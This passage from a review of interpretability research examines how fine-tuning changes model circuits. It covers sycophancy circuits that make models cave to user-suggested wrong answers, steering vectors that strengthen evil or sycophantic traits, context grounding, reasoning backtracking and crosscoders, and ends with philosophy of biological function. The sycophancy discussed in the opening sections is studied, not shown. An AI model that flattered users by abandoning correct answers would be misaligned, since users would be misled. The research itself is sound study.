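They also measured the average difference between the supervised and base models' activations at layer 12 on prompts without cues. Adding this difference to the base model's activations, a technique called steering, made the base model cave on 87% of new prompts. The supervised model caved on 78%, and the base model steered with a random direction caved on 18%. Steering didn't change the base model's weights, so the mechanism that produced the caving must have come from pretraining.

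It is less clear that this machinery is specific to following cues. In chat format, the base model answered 3% of the questions correctly without a cue, and training on the 200 examples raised this to about 50%. The training may have switched on multiple-choice answering in general, with caving as one result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with heads that earlier research linked to choosing an answer letter. Either way, a developer could cause caving in chat without any training data that rewards agreement.

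### Strengthening the effect of a cue

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Gupta and colleagues could compare the models after DPO with the final models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it points to. Susceptibility was higher in the final model in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

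Most of the increases were small. Susceptibility rose by 0.045 to 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B, and by 0.009 to 0.116 across all models except the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3. There it changed by −0.001, but reinforcement learning had changed that model's weights 45 times less than it changed the 8-billion-parameter model's. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the increases, because it included no checkpoint given the same amount of another kind of training. Meta's own instruction-tuned model, built from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, was about 0.15 less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

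To find out what had changed inside the models, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. They ran both on the same prompt and recorded how much each token attended to every other token. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the lowest reader, while everything else used its own weights. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

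$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}.$$

This is the recovery score from activation patching, applied to two checkpoints instead of two prompts. On prompts where the user suggests an answer, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

Much of the strengthening therefore depends on where these six layers attend, though it may have begun in earlier layers, whose outputs shape those attention patterns. Swapping only the queries transferred 54–57% of the difference in OLMo and 46–50% in Tulu. Adjusting only the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint moved susceptibility less than halfway towards that checkpoint's level in OLMo, and did not move it towards that level in Tulu.

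### The control that first failed

Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore required in advance that the chosen layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers moved 63–74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did.

Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer head. Swapping that layer alone moved 64–68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the six chosen layers moved 88–89%. Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets for each pair of checkpoints, which excluded the chosen layers and any layer with readers or the main writer. None of these sets moved as much as 30% of the difference in either direction.

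Leaving layer 17 out of the controls was reasonable because it belongs to the circuit, but the researchers noticed its role only after seeing the results, and they ran the new controls on the same 57 questions. There is good evidence that the difference passes through this region of the network, but weaker evidence that the six chosen layers are special within it. On two kinds of cue not used to choose the layers, the swap moved 48–78% of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference. One Tulu control reached 47% on these cues, which broke another rule set in advance. Gupta and colleagues candidly list 13 such rules that their results did not meet, but nobody outside the project can verify when they set the rules.

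The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. When a user stated a wrong belief before an open trivia question, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of the answers Gemma-2-2b had switched, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching reversed 4 of 56 switched answers, one more than the best random set of heads. The "one circuit" in the title is therefore a circuit for multiple-choice questions, and sycophancy in ordinary conversation may depend largely on other parts of the model.

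### Turning a direction up or down

Prakhar Gupta, who led that study, also tested for strengthening using a direction identified before any further training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) examines prompts that contradict what a model remembers, such as a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that answers "Rome" is following the passage. Gupta and Gupta began with instruction-tuned models, so "pre-existing" means present before their training, not necessarily after pretraining.

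One study computed a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by taking the average activation when the model followed the passage it was given and subtracting the average when it followed its memory. The study then trained the model with nine recipes. DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data. The direction barely turned during this training. By step 160 of 800, the model had reached about 90% of its final score, and the direction computed from the model at that step still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original.

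The heads also stayed largely the same. Gupta and Gupta searched separately for the eight most important heads in the original model and in six of the trained ones, and found at least seven of the original eight in each trained model. None of the original eight were among the top eight for a task that relies on memory.

Adding the original direction to the untrained model raised the share of answers that followed the passage to 57%, compared with 46% for a random direction of the same size. At a strength that did little other damage, adding the direction recovered 35% of DPO's improvement. Subtracting it from the DPO model lowered the share from 70% to 43%, again compared with a random direction.

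Subtracting the direction shows that the DPO model relies on it, but not that DPO's improvement came from it, since a large enough subtraction would presumably also make the original model stop following the passage. Adding the direction gives better evidence, but leaves about two thirds of DPO's improvement unexplained.

Training may not use a direction even if that direction could produce the behaviour. Gupta and Gupta tried five versions of GRPO, and none reliably made the model follow the passage more, though the most basic version raised the model's score on the question-answering task it was rewarded for. The model rarely gave the passage's answer during training, which might have left little to reinforce, but GRPO still added almost nothing when supervised training first made such answers more common.

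*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for persona vectors from the start of pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations linked to a trait such as being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. At 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the researchers had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They probably formed even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

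To test whether post-training keeps these directions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added each early vector to the post-trained model's activations, scaled to match their size. The vectors still brought out their traits, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The researchers conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses traits that pretraining has established. The same steering increased evil and sycophantic behaviour less after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO seems to weaken the effect of these directions.

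These results show that the assistant still responds to the old directions when researchers add them. Showing that it also uses them without this intervention would take an ablation.

### An old signal with a new effect

Reasoning models write long solutions and often backtrack, switching methods with a phrase like "Wait, another approach is..." *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this behaviour to the base model. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

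The researchers had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to label the sentences where it backtracked. They then gave the same text to the base model and recorded its layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those sentences. Subtracting the average activation over all the text gave a direction that reflects how the base model's activations differ from average just before backtracking in the reasoning model's text.

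Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write words such as "wait" far more often. It worked about as well as a direction computed from the reasoning model, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. This difference in the signal's effect on the two models is the evidence for redirection. A wrapper similarly leaves an old computation running and changes how later layers use it.

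Ward and colleagues passed the direction through the unembedding matrix and found that it did not raise the score of the word "wait", which would have been a simpler explanation for the backtracking. Several other directions, including one computed from sentences of ordinary deduction, had much less effect. Random noise also produced some extra backtracking, so the reasoning model may partly be responding to disturbance.

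"Redirected" implies that the signal had an earlier use, but nobody has identified one. Ward and colleagues write in a short post that they tested whether the direction represents uncertainty and got no clear result. The base model may use it for something unrelated to backtracking, or hardly use it at all. The direction is also active in much text where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it does, so it can be only one of several influences on backtracking. These findings come from a single pair of models.

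In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for instructions. They gave OLMo-2 models the same adjective with an instruction to state either its comparative or its antonym. When they copied the activations from the last token of the instruction into a prompt with no instruction, the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words. This happened in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A simple probe could also identify the task from these activations more than 98% of the time in every version.

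Copying from two layers at once helped more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if each layer alone improves a score by 0.05 and both together improve it by 0.4, testing one layer at a time would make both look unimportant. A researcher using ordinary patching could therefore underestimate what the base model has already learned.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that instruction tuning gives these representations the new role of selecting which later heads handle the question. They traced the strongest attention paths from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models, and found that different instructions used nearly the same early heads but different later ones. This is a plausible case of redirection, but the evidence is weak because the pattern also appears in the base model, and the researchers did not intervene on the later heads to test whether the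 answers depend on them.

### Do base models already know how to reason?

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger claim than Ward's, that base models already have the reasoning skills and lack only the tendency to use them at the right moment. The test was to make a base model reason with as little help as possible from its fine-tuned version.

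They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write next. They then combined the two models into a hybrid. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model writes the token while steered by that category's vector.

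Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and a model trained by reinforcement learning 97.2%. The hybrid therefore closed about 94% of the gap. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap. For models trained on another model's written solutions, they report an average of 11%.

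The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that all started from that same base and all score above 95% on the benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Supervised | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
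| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while training on another model's solutions teaches it new ones. The claim in their title therefore applies only to some reasoning models. They acknowledge that the low figures for the supervised models could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

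The figures for reinforcement learning are also open to dispute, because the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which it uses at every token. Both models agree on about 90% of the text the hybrid writes, and the vectors were trained to imitate the reasoning model on the rest. In tests on two models, choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%, so much of the gain depends on which category is chosen. But the reasoning model determines when and in which direction to steer, so the base model never has to plan a solution alone.

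Models trained by reinforcement learning also disagreed with their base models less often, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that such training keeps a model's outputs closer to the original ones. The hybrid therefore has fewer tokens to correct, which may explain part of its success.

The base models' scores may also be too low. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored below the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which suggests that these scores partly reflect trouble with the test's format. So some of the gap that the hybrid closed may have had little to do with reasoning.

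Venhoff's hybrid recovered essentially nothing in two pairs of models, one of which was the pair Ward studied. By Venhoff's measure, then, Ward's base model lacked the skills of its reasoning version. This is compatible with Ward's finding that the base model contained part of the backtracking mechanism, because Ward's direction did not make that model backtrack either. Both results would follow if training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions built new machinery that responds to a signal already present in the base model, although neither study located that machinery.

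## When does fine-tuning add, rewire or damage circuits?

Most of the studies that found stable circuits used tasks the base model could already do. GPT-2 small almost always chose the right name before Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned it, and Llama-7B answered the box-tracking questions correctly two-thirds of the time. But developers often fine-tune a model on a task it does badly. Circuits seem to change more in that case, although the measurements are also less reliable.

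### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* fine-tuned the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem. With rank-32 LoRA, accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18.3% to 80.5%, and accuracy on continuing number sequences rose from 15.7% to 92.7%. It searched for a circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges.

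On every task, the circuits reproduced more than 70% of the model's measured performance, even before fine-tuning. This measure, called faithfulness, compares a circuit with its own model, so a circuit can score as well for reproducing wrong answers as for reproducing right ones. The scores before fine-tuning therefore don't show that the base model had a working circuit for addition.

The researchers measured turnover as the average number of nodes or edges that changed from one checkpoint to the next, divided by the number in the first circuit. If the first circuit has 1,000 edges and an average of 200 change between checkpoints, edge turnover is 20%. Edge turnover was two to three times node turnover. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting components that were already in the old one.

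Some of that difference arises because a node leaves a circuit only when all its edges do. For example, if fine-tuning replaces a circuit's only two edges, A→C and B→D, with A→D and B→C, both original edges go but all four nodes stay. Random changes among edges near the 5% cut-off would also affect edges more than nodes. Because the measure adds up changes between consecutive checkpoints, an edge that leaves and later returns counts twice, even though the first and last circuits both contain it.

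The turnover has a pattern that noise alone would not easily produce. It fell as accuracy levelled off, and edges changed mostly in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. The same difference between nodes and edges appeared with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

They also tested whether the layers whose edges change most matter more for learning. They gave a LoRA rank of 32 to the five layers whose edges had changed most in an earlier run, and a rank of 8 to the rest. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. On most tasks, the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate. If the random layers did not, that could explain part of the gain.

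Even a skill that the base model almost entirely lacks may reuse connections from simpler skills. Pythia solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The circuit for these problems shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the combined circuits for the two steps. But the circuits for the separate steps shared 51 edges with each other, so much of that overlap may be common to arithmetic in general.

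The researchers attribute the contrast with earlier work to the choice of task. Strengthening existing heads may be enough when a model already does a task well, but a model that gets most answers wrong may need to send information along different routes. This is plausible, but the studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues mainly compared heads, which largely persisted in Pythia too. Measuring easy and hard tasks in the same way would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the method.

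### The same measurement on easy and hard tasks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made such a comparison. They trained all the weights of Mistral-7B for ten passes on a target task, while also training it to preserve its answers to a set of school science questions. Their components were single weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one head. They measured the effect $I$ of patching each connection before and after training, and added up the changes:

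$$\text{circuit distance}=\sum_{(i,j)}\left|I_{i\to j}^{\text{before}}-I_{i\to j}^{\text{after}}\right|.$$

They then rescaled the result to make tasks comparable. The table gives distances in units of $10^{-5}$, with ranges where they tested three tasks.

| Condition | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 70% before training | 0.89–1.12 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Only examples the model already got right | 0.80–1.06 | 0.74–0.89 |
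| Accuracy below 40% before training | 1.35–1.89 | 0.67–1.11 |
| No other tasks trained alongside | 1.43 | 0.64 |
| Ten other tasks trained alongside | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 500 training examples | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 training examples | 1.50 | 0.65 |

Attention circuits changed more on every poorly mastered task than on any well-mastered one, which supports the explanation based on task choice. For MLPs, the ranges of change for the two groups of tasks overlapped. Circuits also changed when fine-tuning used only examples the model already answered correctly, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

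The distances probably include substantial sampling error. Chen and colleagues also drew two random fifths of the data, used each to find a circuit in the same model, and correlated the two circuits' edge rankings. For attention, the correlation was 0.68–0.85 on the well-mastered tasks but only 0.45–0.53 on the poorly mastered ones. If the rankings differ that much between samples for one model, some of the distance between two models must come from sampling, and more of it on the poorly mastered tasks. Subtracting the distance between circuits found with two samples at the same checkpoint would have given a fairer figure.

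The paper also concludes that attention circuits change while MLP circuits mostly stay the same, and that skills are therefore less stable than factual knowledge. But the distance is a sum over connections, and Mistral has thousands of attention matrices and only 64 of the MLP matrices counted here, so attention could score higher even if every connection changed by the same amount. Comparing tasks is more informative. Attention distances were 1.54–1.65 on two skill tasks, which involve copying patterns and reversing lists, and 1.15–1.20 on two factual tasks. MLP distances were also higher on the skill tasks, at 0.74–0.84 compared with 0.41–0.46, so the type of task seems to affect how much both kinds of component change.

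### Does the old circuit predict the new one?

Some developers locate the circuit for a task, freeze everything else and train only that circuit. This assumes that the components that matter before training will also matter afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this by training either the 800 matrices that ranked highest for arithmetic in the original model or 800 chosen at random. Both beat training the whole model, but neither was clearly better than the other. Across sets of 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy was 0.71–0.76 with the top-ranked matrices and 0.72–0.75 with random ones.

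This is only indirect evidence that the circuit moved. Many different subsets of a large network can learn a simple task, so random matrices might do well even if ordinary training would have left the original circuit in place.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks, including indirect object identification, and ranked its weight matrices by importance before and after. Only 9 to 12 matrices were in the top 50 both times. The overlap was similar, 10 to 13 out of 50, when they ranked individual weights, which they call "neurons".

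This overlap is low for using the first list to choose what to train, but it is far above chance. Two random sets of 50 from several thousand matrices would usually share one at most, and two random sets of 50 from seven billion weights would share none. The study doesn't report how much the lists from two searches of the same model overlap. In its estimates of importance after training, the top 10 components account for nearly 90% of the total effect of the top 1,000. If real effects are as concentrated, most components in a top-50 list could change order without much consequence.

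Chen, Zhu and Wang then tried to predict the later ranking. They briefly trained the model on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which changed its weights from $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. They assumed that full training would continue in the same direction for $K$ times the distance. If $E$ is a component's estimated effect and $S$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the weights, the predicted effect after training is

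$$E_{\text{after}}\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Suppose a component's effect is now 0.1, and its rate of change along this direction is 0.02 at the start and 0.04 at the far end. The average rate is 0.03, so over a distance of 10 the predicted effect is $0.1+0.03\times10=0.4$. For the highest-ranked components in the experiment, the second term was at least ten times as large as the first, so the prediction depended mainly on the change expected from further training.

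This raised the overlap to 14–18 of the top 50. The team chose the range of $K$ for each task by checking which values best matched the fully trained model, which gave the method some advantage. The best values were below 10 for tasks the model already did well and between 10 and 80 for tasks where it began near zero, which again suggests that new tasks change circuits more.

In this study, choosing weights by their ranking in the original model helped on arithmetic. Training only a fifth of the weights gave 55.8% accuracy with that ranking, 43.8% with random weights and 98.8% with the predicted weights. On logic and language tasks, the original ranking was within a point of random choice.

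### Supervised and reinforcement training on one task

The type of training may also affect how much of a circuit survives. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rojas Nunez and colleagues introduced differential circuit vulnerability, a measure for finding attention heads that supervised fine-tuning weakens more than reinforcement learning does. They used it on one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained to answer science questions.

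For each head $h$, they learned a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the head's output on one chemistry question with its output on an altered version:

$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

Training the masks rewards the answer that fits the altered question and charges a small cost for each head it uses, so a high $m_h$ means that the head carries information needed for the answer. The vulnerable heads are

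$$\mathcal C_{\text{vuln}}=\{h: m_h^{\text{SFT}}<m_h^{\text{RL}}-\delta\},$$

where SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, RL is the model after reinforcement learning, and $\delta$ is a chosen margin. With $\delta=0.1$, a head with values of 0.2 and 0.8 is vulnerable. The definition leaves out the head's value before training. A head that mattered little in the original model and became important only through reinforcement learning would also count, although supervised training had not damaged anything.

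The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit after supervised training had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, while the circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 and included 68%. These circuits are so large that random selection would produce much of the overlap. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The overlap was therefore only 6 percentage points above chance after supervised training, compared with 17 after reinforcement learning.

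The two methods had similar effects when the models had learned little of the new task, and the difference grew as they learned more. In the runs that reached high scores, the supervised model kept 63.5% of the original heads after one pass and 59.0% after two, while the model trained with the other method kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. Neither method changed the most necessary heads more than the rest.

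Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning model from the supervised one, so it had more training in total. Its higher overlap means either that it regained heads that supervised training had dropped or that the two circuit searches happened to give different results. The researchers favour the first explanation, but don't report how much the circuits vary between repeated runs. The circuits were also for chemistry questions, which resemble the training task, so they can't directly show what happened to the circuits behind the general abilities that the supervised model lost. Since the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the result also doesn't show how much of a pretrained circuit survives.

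### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

One round of post-training can leave some representations nearly unchanged and replace others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with their supervised fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions.

One study used pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", to find where the models retrieve facts. It patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and word at a time, and mapped how far each patch moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The maps for the Llama base and instruction-tuned models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, including one taken from data used to fine-tune the supervised model.

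These maps average over many statements and show only the layer and the word, so different heads or neurons could produce the same map. Copying states between models is a stronger test of whether the representations still work. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

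A truthfulness direction in activation space is the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. The same study found that this direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and that the direction from either model could steer the other.

The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, worked in the base model when it was taken from the post-trained model, but the base model's own direction had limited effect in the post-trained model. The base model's later layers seem to be able to turn the right signal into a refusal already, and post-training seems to change which signal the model produces. By contrast, Ward and colleagues found that no direction made the base model backtrack.

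Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why confidence differs between base and post-trained models. These neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any particular token. They act through the final normalisation, which scales all the token scores together and so makes the model more or less certain. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so a change in the set of entropy neurons does not explain the difference in confidence.

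### Features that look new

All these comparisons start from a task or concept the researcher has chosen. To look for changes they haven't thought to test for, researchers can use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers proposed using crosscoders to compare models.

The crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text, $h^{b}$ from the base model and $h^{c}$ from the chat model, and computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature. Each feature has two output vectors, one per model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the activations:

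$$\hat h^{b}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{b},\qquad \hat h^{c}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{c}.$$

Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

$$\|h^b-\hat h^b\|^2+\|h^c-\hat h^c\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^b\|+\|d_j^c\|\right).$$

Researchers then compare the lengths of the two vectors. If they are similar, both models have the feature. If $d_j^b$ is close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

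*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test labels too many features as new. One reason is that the penalty shortens vectors. Suppose a feature has strength $f$ and its true vector in the base model has length $\ell$. The crosscoder minimizes its loss by storing a length of $\ell-\lambda/(2f)$, or zero if that is negative. With $f=1$ and a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.4$, any vector shorter than 0.2 is stored as zero, so a feature that is weak in the base model looks absent.

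The other reason is that the penalty doesn't favour shared features. One shared feature adds $\lambda f(\|d^b\|+\|d^c\|)$ to the loss, and two separate features with the same strength, one for each model, add the same total. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept that both models represent into a "base" feature and a "chat" feature.

To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations after rescaling. They also trained crosscoders that limit the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors. Under this limit, a concept split into two features takes up two places instead of one, so training favours shared features. In Gemma 2 2B, this left a smaller set of features that were largely specific to the chat model. They included features for false information in the user's message,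 personal questions to the assistant and several kinds of refusal. Many were active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

Even these features don't establish that post-training built new circuits, because a new direction may activate later components that the base model already had. The transfer of Du and colleagues' refusal direction suggests that this can happen.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a change that is much easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the same unrelated text to models from before and after such training and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. The training had apparently added a bias that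 was active whatever the text was about. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace.

### Conditions that favour change

A high learning rate has the best experimental support of the conditions that might favour change, because researchers varied it while keeping the task fixed. Larger learning rates removed the shortcut in Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers, altered old computations in Jain and colleagues' models, and made unused representations decay sooner in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

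Circuits also seem to change more when the model performs poorly on a task before fine-tuning. The evidence comes from several models and measures, but researchers compared different tasks, and circuits were hardest to measure on the tasks where they seemed to change most.

Long training gives unused circuits more time to decay, and heads can change roles over billions of tokens of pretraining. The OLMo-2 circuit whose measured necessity fell in the last phase of pretraining may be another example. But the number of training steps alone is a poor predictor of how much a circuit will change. The circuit Chhabra and colleagues studied survived a hundred passes through the same sentences, and edge turnover in Pythia slowed once the model had learned its task.

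So far, fine-tuning on narrow data seems to produce a general bias in the activations, but there is little evidence that it causes more rewiring than broader data. It left a clear trace in the activations on unrelated text, but when Chen and colleagues trained more tasks alongside the target task, the target task's circuit changed more. Broader training uses the same components for more tasks, while narrow training can leave many of them inactive.

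## What do causal-role and historical accounts of function say about a trained network?

Measurements can show that a component survived fine-tuning without showing what it is for. Preference training left the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium almost unchanged but less active. One researcher might say that these neurons still have the function of promoting swear words, and another might say that they have lost it. Philosophers of biology have long had similar disagreements about organs. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, yet only the pumping seems to be its function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* traces the modern discussion to Ernest Nagel and others around the 1950s. Philosophers developed two rival accounts in the 1970s.

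### The heart as part of a system

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that an item's function helps explain how a larger system does something. A part has the function of doing $\phi$ if it can do $\phi$ and a good analysis of some capacity $\psi$ of the whole system relies on that fact. The heart has the function of pumping, for example, because its ability to pump helps explain how the body carries oxygen to its tissues, regardless of how the heart came to be there. Cummins rejected the assumption, common among philosophers, that naming an item's function explains why the item is there. As *Functional Analysis and Etiology* reports his argument, a heart cannot pump until it exists, so its pumping is causally irrelevant to its presence.

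The usual objection to the causal-role account is that it allows too many functions. The circulatory system also makes a characteristic noise, and the heart's thumping explains the rhythm of that noise, so thumping would count as a function of the heart. Cummins anticipated this example and replied that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts' organisation is complex. Explaining oxygen transport by a pump, valves and tubes meets these criteria much better than explaining a noise as a sum of smaller noises, which does badly on all three. But this reply makes function a matter of degree, and researchers still have to choose which capacity to explain.

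Geneticists have had the same argument about the genome. In 2012 the ENCODE project claimed that 80.4% of the human genome consists of "functional elements", a label that covered almost anything with a biochemical effect. In *The role of purifying selection*, Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) accept such a broad usage in medical research, where a stretch of DNA may matter to a disease whatever its history, but reject it as an account of how the genome became so complex. Circuit research could likewise count too many components as functional, because nearly every component affects some score on some prompt.

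This account also has trouble with malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump lacks the capacity, so it seems not to have the function it fails to perform. Causal-role theorists can reply that the system containing a part sets the standard for what the part should do. Mace (2025) argues this for brain circuits in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, and counts failure to perform the relevant role as dysfunction. We can identify a heart's relevant role by looking at other bodies. For a fine-tuned network, the obvious comparison is its base model, but developers may have fine-tuned it in order to change the role. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers, head 9.9 began to raise the score of the repeated name. A causal-role analysis can describe how the head contributes to those answers, but it gives no clear reason to call the head broken.

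Even after researchers choose a capacity, several roles may fit their results. Mace discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in which activating certain cells made mice freeze in fear. At least six functions fit those results. Two of them, storing the memory and indexing a memory that the cortex stores, are incompatible. Researchers can change one part of an artificial network while holding the rest fixed, which neuroscientists cannot yet do with a brain circuit, but Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations for each of their tiny XOR networks.

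### The heart as a product of its past

Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions kept the link between an item's function and its presence. Wright proposed that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping is therefore a function of hearts and thumping is not, since hearts are there because they pump. Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that the article decisively reoriented the debate.

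Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions, though. In Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexample, a hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so the formula wrongly makes releasing gas its function. Neural networks contain real cases of this kind. A neuron that is silent on every input may get no gradient, in which case its silence blocks the only signal that could have made it active again.

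Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991), tied functions more closely to selection. In Neander's version, an organ's function is the effect that helped the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. This also answers Cummins's argument about presence, because the pumping of earlier hearts can explain why a heart exists now, even though its own pumping cannot. Malfunction is easier to explain too, since even a diseased heart that cannot pump belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping.

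The best-known objection to the historical account uses a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a perfect copy of him. The copy's heart would keep the copy alive, but on the historical account it would have no function because the copy has no past. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, whereas many other writers try to analyse how people use the word "function". Chemists can similarly define water as H₂O and exclude a liquid that only looks and tastes like it. A defender of the historical account can add that the copy's heart still has a causal-role function.

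Some real networks have components with an obvious causal role but no training history. Jain and colleagues compiled some of their models directly from a written program, so no training shaped the components that count letters, although their designers' intentions might give them another kind of function. An ordinary copy of a trained model, by contrast, shares the original's history because its weights were copied from the original.

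### Old parts with new uses

A historical account of function also needs a standard for how much of the past counts. In "A Modern History Theory of Functions" (1994), Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. The kiwi's tiny wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but selection has not recently maintained them for flight, so on this account flight is not their function.

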